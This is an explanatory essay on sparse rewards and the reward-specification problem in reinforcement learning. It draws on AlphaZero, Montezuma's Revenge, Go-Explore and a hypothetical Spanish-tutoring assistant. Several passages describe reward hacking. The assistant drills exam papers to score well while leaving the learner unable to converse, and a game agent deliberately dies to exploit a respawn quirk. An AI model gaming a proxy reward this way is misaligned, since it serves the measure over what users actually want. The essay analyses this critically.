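# Sparse Rewards in the Real World and the Problem of Choosing What an Agent Should Optimise

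## Reward learning, and what a game supplies that the world does not

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. The program acts and receives a score, and a training procedure adjusts the program so that it tends to earn higher scores later. Nobody needs to demonstrate the right action, but someone has to decide what the score measures, which is hard outside a few tidy settings.

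Games are the tidiest of those settings, and they made the method famous. In 2013 a neural network learned to play Atari video games from the raw pixels on the screen. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. Plaat (2026) recalls in *Learning to Play* that experts had thought grandmaster-level play was at least ten years away. In both cases the game supplied the objective, because Atari games keep score and Go has a winner, whereas the work of a tutor or a household robot has no built-in score or winner.

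### The loop of trying and adjusting

The *agent* is whatever makes the choices, and the *environment* is everything it acts on. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment and takes an action, and the environment changes in response. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its *policy*. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the numbers inside it. A *reward function* turns what happened at each step into a single number. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) states that this reward signal "defines the goal of the agent".

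A single reward matters less than the total over a whole attempt, or *episode*. That total is the *return*, and it usually counts later rewards for less. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the return from step t onwards as

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.99, a reward of 1 at the end of a 15-step route is worth 0.99¹⁵, about 0.86. A 17-step route to the same reward is worth 0.84, so training favours the shorter one. If γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts. Murphy also gives the discount a second reading, as a probability of 1 − γ that the interaction will stop at the next step. An agent with γ = 1 − 1/T therefore behaves as if it had roughly T steps left.

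The *value function* V(s) is the average return the agent can expect from state s if it keeps to its current policy. Most chess positions bring no reward, but some have a high value because wins usually follow from them. Because the return satisfies Gₜ = rₜ + γGₜ₊₁, a learner can correct its value estimate at each step using the reward it has just received plus its discounted estimate for the next step, without waiting for the episode to end.

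Training then runs in a loop. The agent acts under its current policy, and the training procedure makes actions more likely if they led to a better return than forecast and less likely if they led to a worse one. The agent then acts under the revised policy. It must sometimes try actions that do not look best, or it would never discover better ones. The attempts must also differ in their return, because identical scores give the training procedure no basis for preferring one action to another.

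How often scores differ depends on the form of the reward. Murphy describes two forms for a task with a goal state. The first gives the agent 1 when it reaches the goal and 0 otherwise. This is a *sparse reward*, which changes only on rare events such as success. The second scores how closely the current state resembles the goal. This is a *dense reward*, which changes at most steps and so shows early whether the agent is getting closer. But someone has to choose the measure of resemblance, and a poor choice will direct the agent toward something other than the goal.

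### AlphaZero, and the same program trained to lose

AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, shows the whole loop with a very simple reward. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave the program the rules of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go but no human games, and trained a separate copy for each game. The program receives no reward during a game. When the game ends, the rules determine its outcome z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

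The neural network takes a board position and produces a probability for each possible move, along with a number v, the value function, that predicts z. Before each move, the program runs 800 simulated lines of play from the current position, favouring moves that the network rates as likely and that lead to positions with a high v. It plays both sides this way. After the game, training reduces the squared error (z − v)² and shifts the network's move probabilities towards the moves favoured in the search. The revised network plays the next games. In chess, nine hours of training produced 44 million games. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours, and lost no games in a 100-game match against it.

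*We need a field of Reward Function Design* imagines the same program with +1 for losing and −1 for winning. Training still pulls v towards z, so v is now high in positions that lead to defeat. The search still favours moves with a high v, so it picks losing moves, and the network learns to copy the search. No other code has to change, and the program gets better and better at losing. Losing is harder than it sounds because in self-play the opponent is also trying to lose. In chess, each side would have to force the other to deliver checkmate. The essay's own example is the board game Reversi, where the result is a master of "Anti-Reversi", which is really a different game.

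So the same learning algorithm works equally well for either objective, and only the sign of the reward specifies which one the designers wanted. The lecture *Reward is Enough* draws a more hopeful lesson from AlphaGo. Earlier Go programs treated the shape of stones, local tactics and endgames as separate problems, whereas AlphaGo had the single aim of winning and became good at all of them in the process. A simple reward can therefore produce a great deal of skill, whether or not it is the right reward.

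### What the game was supplying

AlphaZero's success owed a good deal to the game as well as the algorithm, partly because a game's rules determine its result. Defining that result still took some human work. Mathewson (2024) points out in *The Reward Problem* that Go players do not fully agree on what counts as a finished, won position, so DeepMind used a version of the rules that gives every game a computable score. Silver and colleagues also had to decide how to score chess games that ran too long, and counted them as draws. These were small decisions, and once they were made, no one needed to judge a game again.

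The program could start a new game whenever one ended. It played forty-four million games in nine hours, or more than 1,300 a second, spread over thousands of processors. A person playing ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play as many. Each game also began from the same position, whatever had happened in the one before, so a difference in results could be attributed to the play and to chance.

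The simulator was fast, and it reproduced chess exactly, so whatever AlphaZero learned there held in a real match. A simulation of a robot arm only approximates friction, and an agent can learn to exploit the approximation. AlphaZero's failures also did no harm, even though it began by moving at random and played terribly for a very large number of games.

Self-play added an opponent of equal strength, since the latest network played both sides. This largely explains why the agent could learn so much from a reward that came only at the end of the game. Every decisive game has a winner, so even a beginner that moves at random sometimes wins, and as the agent improves its opponent improves too. Success was therefore not rare across games, even though each game gave only one reward.

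Not every game supplies a reward that an agent can learn from quickly. OpenAI's agents for Dota, a long team battle game, learned from a mix of intermediate rewards that experts on the game had chosen. Adding intermediate rewards to a sparse one to speed up learning is called *reward shaping*. Mathewson cites OpenAI's comparison run, in which the agent got only a reward for winning and a penalty for losing. That agent trained about ten times more slowly and stalled for a while midway through training.

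Some work outside games also has a fixed result. A *verifiable reward* is one given by an automatic check, for example when a program passes its tests or a calculation ends in the correct answer. AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, learned through "continual interaction with a formal proving system", according to TechRepublic's *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*. The proof checker determines whether a proof is valid, roughly as the rules of chess determine who has won. It also lets the system restart freely and fail without harm, which is a large part of why mathematics and programming suit this kind of training. Most other things people want done have no such checker. As Mathewson puts it, researchers program their test environments, but "we do not program the world".

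### Four conditions that share one name

The phrase "sparse reward", which people often use to describe the trouble with rewards outside games, covers at least four different conditions, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Rewards may be sparse simply because success is rare. An agent trying combinations on a lock with a million settings finds out immediately whether each one works, so there is no doubt about which combination opened the lock, but almost every attempt fails. A better search method would help, and so would any hint about where to look.

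Delay is a separate problem. A fruit grower choosing between two rootstocks may do well with either, but learns how well only when the trees bear fruit some years later. A chess result can also come many moves after a decision, but AlphaZero finished a game in seconds, and the network that played it had hardly changed by then. After several years, the grower's methods have changed and perhaps the climate has too, and the grower can complete only a handful of such trials in a working life.

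Other feedback is prompt and frequent but doesn't show what caused the outcome. A patient with back pain follows a doctor's advice and feels better within the week, but so do many patients who follow no advice. Working out which of many earlier actions caused a later success or failure is the problem of *credit assignment*. Chess has this problem too, since a win may result from a quiet move early on or from the opponent's blunder much later. But a chess program can return to any position and play on from it any number of times, while the doctor cannot rerun the patient's week without the advice.

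Finally, there may be no report because nobody has defined success. This can be partly true even of a racing game. Mathewson describes an agent that Sony AI trained to play the driving game Gran Turismo. It was supposed to respect the sportsmanship of racing, which Sony's researchers called important but under-specified. The rules define winning as crossing the line first, but they leave fair driving to the drivers' judgment. More attempts or a faster simulator would not have supplied the missing definition. Writing a definition down may not be enough either, because a reward function can respond only to what somebody or something detects. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* gives the example of a penalty for lying, which sounds like a good idea but in operation is the same as a penalty for getting caught lying, which sounds like a bad one.

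### An assistant that teaches Spanish

All four conditions can occur together in one ordinary request. Suppose a woman asks an AI assistant to help her learn Spanish. She has booked an exam in six months, but her real goal is to talk with her husband's parents in Seville, who speak no English.

The assistant's developers began with *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of existing data before it receives any reward. A language model learns to predict the next word of a text, and *Reward is Enough* credits this task with major recent advances in language. The assistant can therefore already write good Spanish and explain the subjunctive. But pretraining does not teach it whether this learner needs a grammar drill or half an hour of halting conversation tonight.

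The state is everything the assistant knows about her so far, each action is its next message, and the episode lasts six months. The obvious reward is 1 if she passes the exam and 0 if she fails. For a complete beginner aiming high, a pass may be rare, and it certainly comes late. At 20 messages a day, the exam is about 3,600 steps away, so with γ at 0.99 a pass would be worth about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ at the first lesson, which is practically zero. The developers could raise γ to about 0.9997, by Murphy's rule of thumb, but the pass would then credit all 3,600 messages to a similar degree, whether or not they helped. She may also have passed because of an evening class, or because she spent the spring watching Spanish television.

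The five things that chess supplied are mostly missing as well. Nobody can return her to knowing no Spanish and try another method. Another model could simulate a student, but the simulation wouldn't match how she forgets and gets discouraged. If the assistant teaches badly, she loses six months of evenings.

Her *intended objective*, meaning what the user or designer wants whether or not anyone has written it down, is something like being at ease at a dinner table in Seville. The exam result is a *proxy reward*, a measurable quantity that training uses in its place. People who pass Spanish exams do tend to speak better Spanish, but an assistant that drilled her on past papers might raise her chance of passing and leave her unable to follow her father-in-law's jokes. Training on the exam result would still reward the assistant. This is an example of *reward hacking*, in which an agent scores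 well in a way its designers did not intend. She may not be able to say exactly what she wants instead, and it may change once she has been to Seville.

Two problems follow. The first is how an agent can learn from a given reward when the signal is rare, late or ambiguous. The second, the *specification problem*, is how to write or obtain a reward function that matches the intended objective. Mathewson makes the same distinction between the "RL Problem" and the "Reward Problem", and complains that most research takes the reward as given. In practice, solutions to the two problems conflict. A weekly vocabulary quiz would give the assistant far more to learn from than one exam, but it is even further than the exam from the intended objective, the dinner in Seville.

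Researchers hold four main views on where the objective should come from. David Silver and Richard Sutton, whose proposal TechRepublic summarises, would take it from *grounded signals*, quantities measured in the environment such as exam results, profit or energy consumption. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* starts from the human brain, where innate drives such as hunger and pain act as the reward function, and looks for motives that designers could build into an artificial learner. Mathewson defends the view that rewards will keep coming from people, and that the task is to infer them better from what people do, choose and say. A reader's comment beneath *We need a field of Reward Function Design* describes a fourth option, in which developers of language models write the objective in ordinary language and have another model judge behaviour against the text.

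## Why rare rewards stall learning from scratch

Even a reward that describes the task perfectly can be useless to a learner that starts with no knowledge. It begins by acting more or less at random, and if it never reaches the reward that way, training has no signal for improving its behaviour. How soon random behaviour reaches the reward depends mostly on how many things must go right in a row.

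### Twenty pairs of doors

Suppose an agent has to get through a corridor of 20 rooms. Each room has two identical doors. One opens onto the next room and the other onto a cupboard, where the attempt ends. The agent can see which room it is in. It gets a reward of 1 for passing the last door and 0 for everything else, including getting further along the corridor.

An agent that picks doors at random gets through all 20 rooms with probability (1/2)²⁰, or about once in 1.05 million attempts. A simulator running 1,000 attempts a second would need about 17 minutes, on average, to produce the first success. A physical robot making one attempt a minute, day and night, would need two years. Adding ten more rooms multiplies both times by 1,024, to about 12 days and 2,000 years.

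Until the agent first earns a reward, its failures teach it nothing, because each one returns 0, as the agent predicted. *An Overview of Environmental Features that Impact Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Catacora Ocana, Capobianco and Nardi, 2023) describes the expected return in this situation as flat. The agent has no reason to prefer any action, so it keeps trying all of them evenly, even though this was already failing.

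Strictly speaking, the return is not quite flat. If pₖ is the agent's probability of choosing the right door in room k, its chance of success is

J = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₂₀

Raising one of these probabilities from 0.5 to 0.6 raises J by a fifth, from 0.95 in a million to 1.14 in a million. The agent would need many millions of attempts to detect this improvement.

A little prior knowledge makes success much more likely. A learner from scratch starts by picking the right door 50% of the time. By the same formula, an agent that picks correctly 70% of the time succeeds about once in 1,250 attempts, and at 90% it succeeds about once in eight. Pretraining can give an agent that kind of start, which is partly how the four language-model agents in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) could finish the game in 27 hours.

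### After the first success

After one success, the agent still has to work out which of its choices produced it. In the corridor, every door mattered, so it is correct to credit all 20 choices. Suppose instead that only five of the rooms have a cupboard, and both doors lead onward in the other 15. Random play now succeeds fairly often, about once in 32 attempts, but training after a success makes all 20 choices more likely, including the 15 that made no difference. The useful choices stand out only over many successes, because the right doors in the five rooms appear in every success, while each door in the other 15 appears in about half.

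This gets harder as tasks get longer, even if the final score is finely graded. Suppose each of N choices independently moves the final score up or down by one point. Switching one choice changes the score by 2 points, while the other N − 1 choices make the score vary with a standard deviation of √(N − 1). The agent needs about 4(N − 1) attempts for the effect of that one choice to reach two standard errors. That is 76 attempts for a task of 20 choices, and more than 14,000 six-month courses for the Spanish assistant, with its 3,600 messages.

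A value function can reduce these numbers, but the agent has to learn it from the same rare successes. In the simplest version, where each update uses information from only one step ahead, the first success raises only the last room's value. The next pass raises the value of the room before it, and the increases continue back through the corridor one room at a time.

### Montezuma's Revenge

The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge is a real version of the corridor. The player guides an explorer, Panama Joe, through underground rooms full of ladders, ropes and deadly skulls. The player earns the first points by picking up a key, which takes about 70 decisions to reach, according to Lintunen and Machado (2026) in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*. Joe must then carry the key back to where he started and unlock a door.

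The early scores explain why the game became a standard test. The deep Q-network (DQN) of 2015, which learned to estimate the return of each action from the pixels on the screen, did well at many Atari games. But Catacora Ocana and colleagues report that it never scored above zero on this one in 50 million frames, or nearly ten days of continuous play. General-purpose learners stayed below the level of inexperienced human players for years. A 2018 method called random network distillation (RND), which gave the agent a bonus for unfamiliar screens, was among the first to do better, though *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) reports that most methods driven by such curiosity rewards still score nothing on this game.

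Some of the progress also depended on a quirk of the game. One learner with a novelty bonus explored around 15 rooms per run by killing Joe as soon as he had the key. The game then returned him to his starting point with the key, so he didn't have to walk back. When experimenters cut his six lives to one, the same learner never got out of the first room.

The big improvement came from Go-Explore, an algorithm that Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) present in *First return, then explore*. They argued that ordinary exploration falls short because learners forget how to reach promising places they have found, and because random moves usually stop them from returning even to places they remember. The corridor example shows how serious the second problem is. An agent that knows the first 19 doors but acts at random on one step in ten will take a wrong door 5% of the time, so it reaches room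 20 in only 38% of attempts. With 100 known doors, it would succeed in fewer than 1% of attempts.

Go-Explore separates returning from exploring:

1. The program keeps an archive of places the agent has reached. It shrinks each screen to a coarse grey image and treats screens with the same coarse image as one place, or "cell". For every cell it stores the best route found so far.
2. It picks a cell from the archive, favouring promising ones.
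3. It returns to that cell without exploring on the way. In the main version it simply loads a saved copy of the game from that moment.
4. It explores from there with 100 random actions, repeating the previous action 95% of the time so that Joe keeps moving in a consistent direction.
5. It adds any new cells to the archive, replaces a stored route if the new one is better, and goes back to step 2.

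In the corridor, a program that always resumed from the furthest room would need about 40 tries instead of a million, because each room takes two tries on average and it never has to repeat the earlier ones. This saving depends on the wrong doors leading only to cupboards. If they led to more rooms, all different, the archive would fill up with hundreds of thousands of them and saved states would help very little.

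This search produces a list of button presses that works only in one exact run of the game. A further phase turns the list into a policy by starting the agent near the end of the recorded route, letting it practise until it does as well as the recording, and then moving the starting point earlier. During this phase, the simulator sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the one it chose, so a memorised sequence no longer works.

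The resulting policies averaged 43,791 points, against 4,753 for an average human player. Ecoffet and colleagues also tried a version whose cells recorded the room, Joe's position, the level and the keys he held. It averaged 1,731,645, above the human record of 1.2 million at the time. A default time limit in OpenAI Gym, a software toolkit for testing learning agents, held the score down, though the game itself has no such limit. With the limit removed, one agent frequently passed 40 million after the equivalent of 58 hours of play.

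### What saved states are worth

Most of this depends on step 3, which few things outside a computer allow. Even Atari games normally give players no way to revisit an arbitrary moment, so the researchers used software that imitated the console and could save and reload the game (UBC Computer Science, 2021).

Ecoffet and colleagues also built a version that returns to the chosen cell by playing, with a policy trained to do so, instead of reloading a saved state. Given the same information about rooms and keys, it averaged 97,728 points on Montezuma's Revenge, far above the human average but about an eighteenth of the reloading version's score. Returning before exploring therefore helps even without reloading, but reloading accounts for much of the headline result.

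Go-Explore was also tested on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up an object and put it on a particular shelf, in some cases behind a latched door. The arm earned a reward only when the object was in place. PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, found no reward in a billion frames. Go-Explore quickly found successful routes, and the policies trained on them worked in 99% of trials. But it again depended on the simulator, reloading saved states throughout and reading the positions of the gripper, doors and latches directly.

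The best recent result without game-specific knowledge still relies on reloading. In *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, Mhammedi and Cohan (2026) use a search method called GowU, which runs many copies of the game at once, each taking between 3 and 20 random steps at a time. When Joe dies in one copy, the program overwrites it with the highest-scoring surviving copy, breaking ties in favour of the least familiar state. A second phase then trains a policy backward along the best routes, as in Go-Explore. GowU does not need the game to be divided into cells by hand, and it copes with some randomness in the game. The trained policies averaged 196,312 points, and the best run reached 263,111. Mhammedi and Cohan acknowledge that this kind of reloading is often impractical on physical systems.

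| Player | Points in Montezuma's Revenge | Special help | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, 2015 | 0 | None | Catacora Ocana and colleagues |
| Average human | 4,753 | | Ecoffet and colleagues |
| RND, 2018 | 8,152 | Bonus for novelty | Mhammedi and Cohan |
| Go-Explore, 2020 | 43,791 | Saved states | Ecoffet and colleagues |
| Go-Explore without reloading, 2020 | 97,728 | Rooms, positions and keys | Ecoffet and colleagues |
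| GowU, 2026 | 196,312 | Saved states | Mhammedi and Cohan |
| Human record, as of 2021 | 1.3 million | | Catacora Ocana and colleagues |
| Go-Explore with game knowledge, 2020 | 1,731,645 | Saved states; rooms, positions and keys | Ecoffet and colleagues |

Agents that learn by playing a single copy of the game from start to finish, as a robot would have to learn from a single life, have made much less progress. Wayfarer, the agent that Lintunen and Machado published in October 2026, tries to reach rewards in fewer decisions. It looks for features of its situation that change slowly, such as which region of the map it is in, and trains skills that push each feature up or down. It can then choose a skill as if it were a single action. With skills learned in the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, the agent can reach the key in a handful of decisions instead of 70. In Private Eye, a detective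 game, one skill reached an important item that takes about 600 correct decisions to reach with single moves.

Shorter chains of decisions make success more likely and leave fewer choices to credit for it. At 100 million frames, learning skills that shorten these chains multiplied Wayfarer's median score on ten difficult Atari games by about 2.5. Yet after 200 million frames, about 39 days of continuous play, all the agents in the comparison still struggled on these games. None scored above zero in Pitfall!, and none beat the human reference player in Montezuma's Revenge.

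### Other ways to make success less rare

Several older methods also leave the goal unchanged and help the learner encounter success more often. Each works only where its own requirements are met.

*Hindsight relabelling* lets an agent learn from failed attempts. Suppose a robot tries to push a puck to point A and leaves it at point B. The training procedure rewrites the record as though B had been the target, so the attempt counts as a success and the robot can learn from it how its pushes move the puck. Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* that the method applies to tasks with many possible goals, and that its use with camera images has been limited. The method also requires a policy that takes the goal as an input and an automatic test of whether the agent has reached any given goal. It would be little use in chess,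 because relabelling a defeat as success at reaching the final position would teach a program to reach lost positions, not to win.

A *reverse curriculum* starts the agent near the goal and moves the starting point farther away as the agent learns. In the corridor, an agent placed in room 20 succeeds half the time. Once it has learned that door, it starts in room 19, where only one choice is new. Continuing this way, it can master the whole corridor in about 40 attempts. Catacora Ocana and colleagues describe 2017 experiments in which a simulated robot arm with seven joints had to fit a ring over a peg or turn a key in a lock, with a reward only for finishing. A standard algorithm made no progress on either task without a reverse curriculum but did well with one.

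The method requires designers to know what a finished state looks like and to be able to place the agent next to it. The world must also be reversible, because the method finds new starting points by working outwards from the goal. If the goal lies at the bottom of a cliff that the agent cannot climb, the search never gets back to the top, where the real task begins. A tutoring company could imitate the method by starting with students who are almost fluent and moving gradually to beginners, but the beginners would be different people, and what works for nearly fluent students may not work for them.

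A demonstration supplies the first success directly. An imitator that copies the demonstrated choice at each door with 90% accuracy gets through the corridor once in eight attempts, and ordinary reinforcement learning can continue from there. But someone must be able to do the task and record it in a form that matches what the agent sees and does. Mhammedi and Cohan add that imitation is not enough to surpass people, since the agent must find behaviour that nobody has shown it.

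Self-play kept AlphaZero's wins frequent, and in two-player games it also helps exploration, because an agent can always reach a new strategy from the one it already has. Researchers have tried to create a similar contest in single-agent tasks. In a 2018 method, a setter policy acts for a while, and an imitator policy then has to end up in the same state. The setter earns a reward if the imitator fails, and the imitator earns one if it succeeds, so together they reach more and more of the environment. For the contest to be fair, the imitator has to start where the setter started, which again requires a reset. The imitator can instead try to undo what the setter did, but this works only in a reversible environment. Neither version guarantees that the invented tasks resemble the task people want done.

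### Four robots that learned from a constant penalty

Despite these difficulties, Vasan and colleagues showed in 2024 that a physical robot can learn from sparse rewards in an afternoon, without demonstrations or resets to arbitrary states. Their robots received −1 at every step until they reached a target, so the return measured only how long they took. If an attempt ran out of time, the robot moved to a new starting position, received a further penalty for the delay and kept the same target. For example, a robot that times out three times at 100 steps, is penalised 20 each time and then reaches the target in 25 steps has a return of −385.

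The robots were two industrial-style arms, a wheeled base and a small toy-like rover. Each had to bring a camera or a fingertip close to a target, such as a bean bag on a table or the symbol on a charger, and the attempt ended when the target filled a set share of the camera image. All four learned from scratch using pixels, with five separate runs per task. Vasan and colleagues give the training time as two to three hours, but their detailed figures range from about 1.1 hours of robot experience for the quickest tasks to 4.4 for the rover, not counting resets or battery charging.

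They could do this because they first checked how often an untrained robot would succeed by luck. Each robot moved at random for 20,000 steps, which took between 13 and 33 minutes, and the researchers counted how often it hit the target. They looked for at least ten hits, a rate at which about one in eight of the small batches of experience used for each training update would contain a success. The four robots averaged between 11 and 19 hits.

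The time limit on each attempt considerably affected the number of hits. One robot arm averaged 13 hits with a six-second limit and fewer than 8 with a 30-second limit. A long limit gives the robot more time to find the target, but also more time to stay stuck somewhere useless. In simulated tasks, with 30 runs for each setting, the time limits that produced more lucky hits also led to better learning.

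The untrained policy's hit rate is therefore a useful early sign of whether a sparse reward will work, although the evidence comes mainly from the simulations. The researchers set up the robot tasks to pass the threshold, so those runs provide little evidence about what happens below it. The result also fits the corridor arithmetic quite well. With the six-second limit, the arm hit its target in roughly one random attempt in ten, while the agent in the corridor succeeds once in a million. The simulated arm that PPO failed to train also had a sparse reward, but random movement never put the object on the shelf.

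In a simulated reaching task, agents rewarded for getting closer to the target learned faster than agents given a constant penalty, but the agents trained on the penalty, once trained, reached the target two to three times as quickly. The difference was small on the two real arms. Slower learning may therefore be acceptable in exchange for a reward that is simple to state, provided agents reach the target by chance often enough.

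The Spanish assistant could not pass the preliminary check, because twenty thousand messages cover fewer than six of its six-month courses. The count could not reach ten even if every student passed.

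## The view that signals in the world can serve as the reward

The Spanish assistant would see too few exams to learn from them, and passing the exam is not quite what its user wants. David Silver, who led the development of AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, have made a proposal relevant to both problems. They think the world already offers many measurements that could serve as rewards, and that an agent learning from these could discover things no human teacher would have known to encourage. The proposal builds on a claim Sutton made two decades ago about what a goal is.

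### The reward hypothesis

In 2004, Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, which is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be understood as maximising the expected cumulative sum of a single number that the agent receives (reported in Taha, *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*).

"Expected" means that the agent should do well on average, not only when it is lucky. Because rewards are added up over time, a loss now can be worth taking for a larger gain later, as when a chess player gives up a queen to force checkmate. The agent must receive the reward from its environment, so it cannot decide to be satisfied. The 2021 paper *Reward is Enough*, by Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton, counts even an agent's body as part of its environment, which makes hunger a received signal.

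A single number can still combine several aims. A delivery robot that should be both quick and careful might receive a reward of 1 for each parcel it delivers and lose 50 for each one it breaks. These values make one breakage as bad as 50 deliveries are good, whether or not the designers thought of it that way. The reward hypothesis holds only for goals that meet certain conditions, which *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) sets out to specify.

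If Sutton is right, some reward function expresses what the Spanish learner wants from her dinners in Seville, but his hypothesis gives no method for finding it.

### A squirrel, a kitchen robot and a pebble collector

Silver and his co-authors also make a claim in the 2021 paper that they warn readers not to confuse with Sutton's. They propose that when an agent pursues a single goal, even a simple one, in a rich environment, it develops perception, language, social skill and the other abilities associated with intelligence because it needs them to earn its reward.

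The main example is a squirrel whose only reward is relief from hunger. It has to identify good nuts, handle them, choose where to store them and remember the places. Since other squirrels steal, it also does better if it can bluff about where its store is. All of these abilities help it eat.

A kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness would need to tell clean plates from dirty ones despite glare and clutter. It would also benefit from understanding conversation, because people often mention what they are about to cook, and from persuading small children to make less mess. Silver and his co-authors doubt that an agent would learn as much by copying people. They point out that a large data set of squirrels collecting nuts is unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester.

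"Reward is Enough" also suggests that many different rewards would produce similar abilities. An agent that earned 1 for each round pebble it collected might learn about tides, recruit people to help, quarry and shape new pebbles, and found a corporation to collect them. This is fairly persuasive as a thought experiment about ability, but it doesn't solve the specification problem, because the pebble corporation would be very capable at something nobody wants. The paper's kitchen robot has a more useful goal, but a footnote suggests that a person might measure cleanliness by inspecting the kitchen now and then, so even this reward may come from human judgement.

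Silver and his co-authors do not guarantee how much experience an agent would need to learn, and they accept that over very long streams of experience, "without intermediate feedback, learning is not possible". They expect agents to draw on other information too, including the behaviour of others around them and predictions of what they will observe next. In the *Reward is Enough* lecture, which draws on the paper, the lecturer says that coming up with the right reward functions is "surprisingly easy" under certain circumstances.

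### Why human ratings could hold an agent back

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton consider which rewards to use. Developers of language models often ask people to rate a model's answers, and train the model to earn higher ratings. Silver and Sutton call this human *prejudgement*, because the rater decides whether an action is good before anyone has seen its consequences. They argue that relying on it usually puts "an impenetrable ceiling on the agent's performance". If raters undervalue a strategy, it earns a low reward and training discourages it.

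The standard example is AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol. Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, recalls that the experts commenting on the game were sure the move was a mistake, though it later proved key to AlphaGo's win. Suppose such a move wins 60% of games and the conventional one wins 50%, but human raters give the unusual move 2 out of 10 and the conventional one 8. An agent that learns from results will play the unusual move more often, while one that learns from the ratings will gradually stop playing it, and then nobody finds out that it was better.

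People can often recognise a good answer that they could not have produced, so the limit that human ratings place on an agent is probably somewhat above the raters' own ability. The argument for such a limit is strongest where an action looks bad but turns out well. Silver and Sutton extend the argument to whole ways of thinking. They suggest that an agent trained 5,000 years ago on human reasoning and expert answers might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits. People got past each older way of thinking by making predictions, running experiments and changing their minds, and an agent would need to do the same.

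The best example of learning from results in "Welcome to the Era of Experience" is AlphaProof. It began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people, then generated a hundred million more with a proof checker, which verified them all. But AlphaProof did start from human work, and most tasks have no such checker.

For less clearly defined tasks, Silver and Sutton propose using grounded signals as the reward. A health assistant could use resting heart rate, hours of sleep and activity levels, while an agent looking for stronger materials could use the tensile strength that a simulator calculates. They also list costs, error rates, profit and likes on online posts.

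People can also supply grounded signals. Someone who has eaten a cake can report whether it was tasty, whereas an expert who reads the recipe can only predict it. Silver and Sutton would reward an assistant based on the eater's report, and they expect better cakes as a result. They want the judgement to come after the consequences, whoever makes it.

Using signals from the world as the reward deals with mistaken forecasts, but it doesn't determine which consequences count. Likes and profit can be accurate measurements of what happened and still be the wrong things to optimise, because an agent could increase either in ways that leave people worse off.

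### A reward that adapts to its user

Silver and Sutton recognise this difficulty. They write that pursuing a single signal with great skill might be enough to produce broad intelligence, but does not seem to give people a general assistant they can steer. They therefore sketch a two-level scheme, which they do not test experimentally, and allow that other approaches may also work.

At the lower level, a neural network acts as the reward function. It takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs one number. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. The agent then learns through ordinary reinforcement learning to increase that number.

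At the upper level, the user occasionally reports how satisfied they are. Training uses this feedback to adjust the reward network, which may then weight the same signals differently or use different ones. The agent then learns from the revised reward.

Silver and Sutton describe the scheme in words, but notation makes its two levels easier to separate. Let w be the adjustable numbers inside the reward network, and R_w the reward it produces.

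- Lower level: find the policy π_w that gets the highest expected return when the reward is R_w.
- Upper level: find the w whose policy π_w leaves the user most satisfied.

The division of labour is meant to let a little human feedback guide a lot of learning, since the agent can learn from thousands of measurements between one user rating and the next. Silver and Sutton also expect agents to build a *world model*, which predicts the results of each action, including its reward. A health assistant could then compare the likely effects of recommending a gym and recommending a podcast before suggesting either.

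They describe the scheme another way in a footnote. The user's feedback can count as the agent's one overall objective, provided it reflects real consequences. The network's output is then an *intrinsic reward*, meaning one computed inside the agent, that helps it achieve that objective. On this reading, the proposal departs less from human feedback than its case against human ratings suggests, because people still set the direction, though they judge results instead of individual actions.

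### The Spanish assistant at both levels

Silver and Sutton themselves give the example of a user who asks for help learning Spanish, where the reward function returns her exam results. For the woman with in-laws in Seville, a designer could add signals that arrive sooner. Suppose she takes a weekly quiz and has an unscripted call with a Spanish speaker, each scored out of 100.

The reward network does not yet know much about her, so it starts by giving the quiz a weight of 0.8 and the call a weight of 0.2. The assistant can teach in two ways:

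| Teaching method | Quiz | Call | Reward at first (0.8 and 0.2) | Reward after correction (0.4 and 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly drills | 90 | 20 | 76 | 48 |
| Mostly conversation | 70 | 80 | 72 | 76 |

At the lower level, the assistant learns that drills bring more reward, so it drills her. After a month she calls her mother-in-law, understands very little, and rates the course 3 out of 10. The upper level then lowers the quiz's weight to 0.4 and raises the call's to 0.6. Conversation now brings more reward, so the assistant changes how it teaches.

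In this version the correction works well partly because the example supplies the right one. A rating of 3 shows that something is wrong, but not what. She might have been tired, or disliked the assistant's jokes. The upper level therefore has its own credit assignment problem, with only six monthly ratings for the 3,600 messages the assistant sends. Developers could try different weights on thousands of learners and compare their ratings, but many of those learners may only want to pass the exam. The network has to infer from what she has said that she is not one of them.

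The size of the correction also matters. With these scores, drills earn more reward whenever the quiz's weight is above 0.75. Lowering the weight from 0.8 to 0.76 would not change how the assistant teaches, so the next rating would probably be no better, and the developers might conclude that the weights were not the problem.

The scheme solves part of the specification problem. Nobody has to write a new reward function for each request, since the network turns a loosely worded goal into a choice of measurements. If the first choice is wrong, it can be corrected. But the network has no independent way to check whether those measurements add up to what the user wants. It relies on the user's judgement, which it receives as a satisfaction score.

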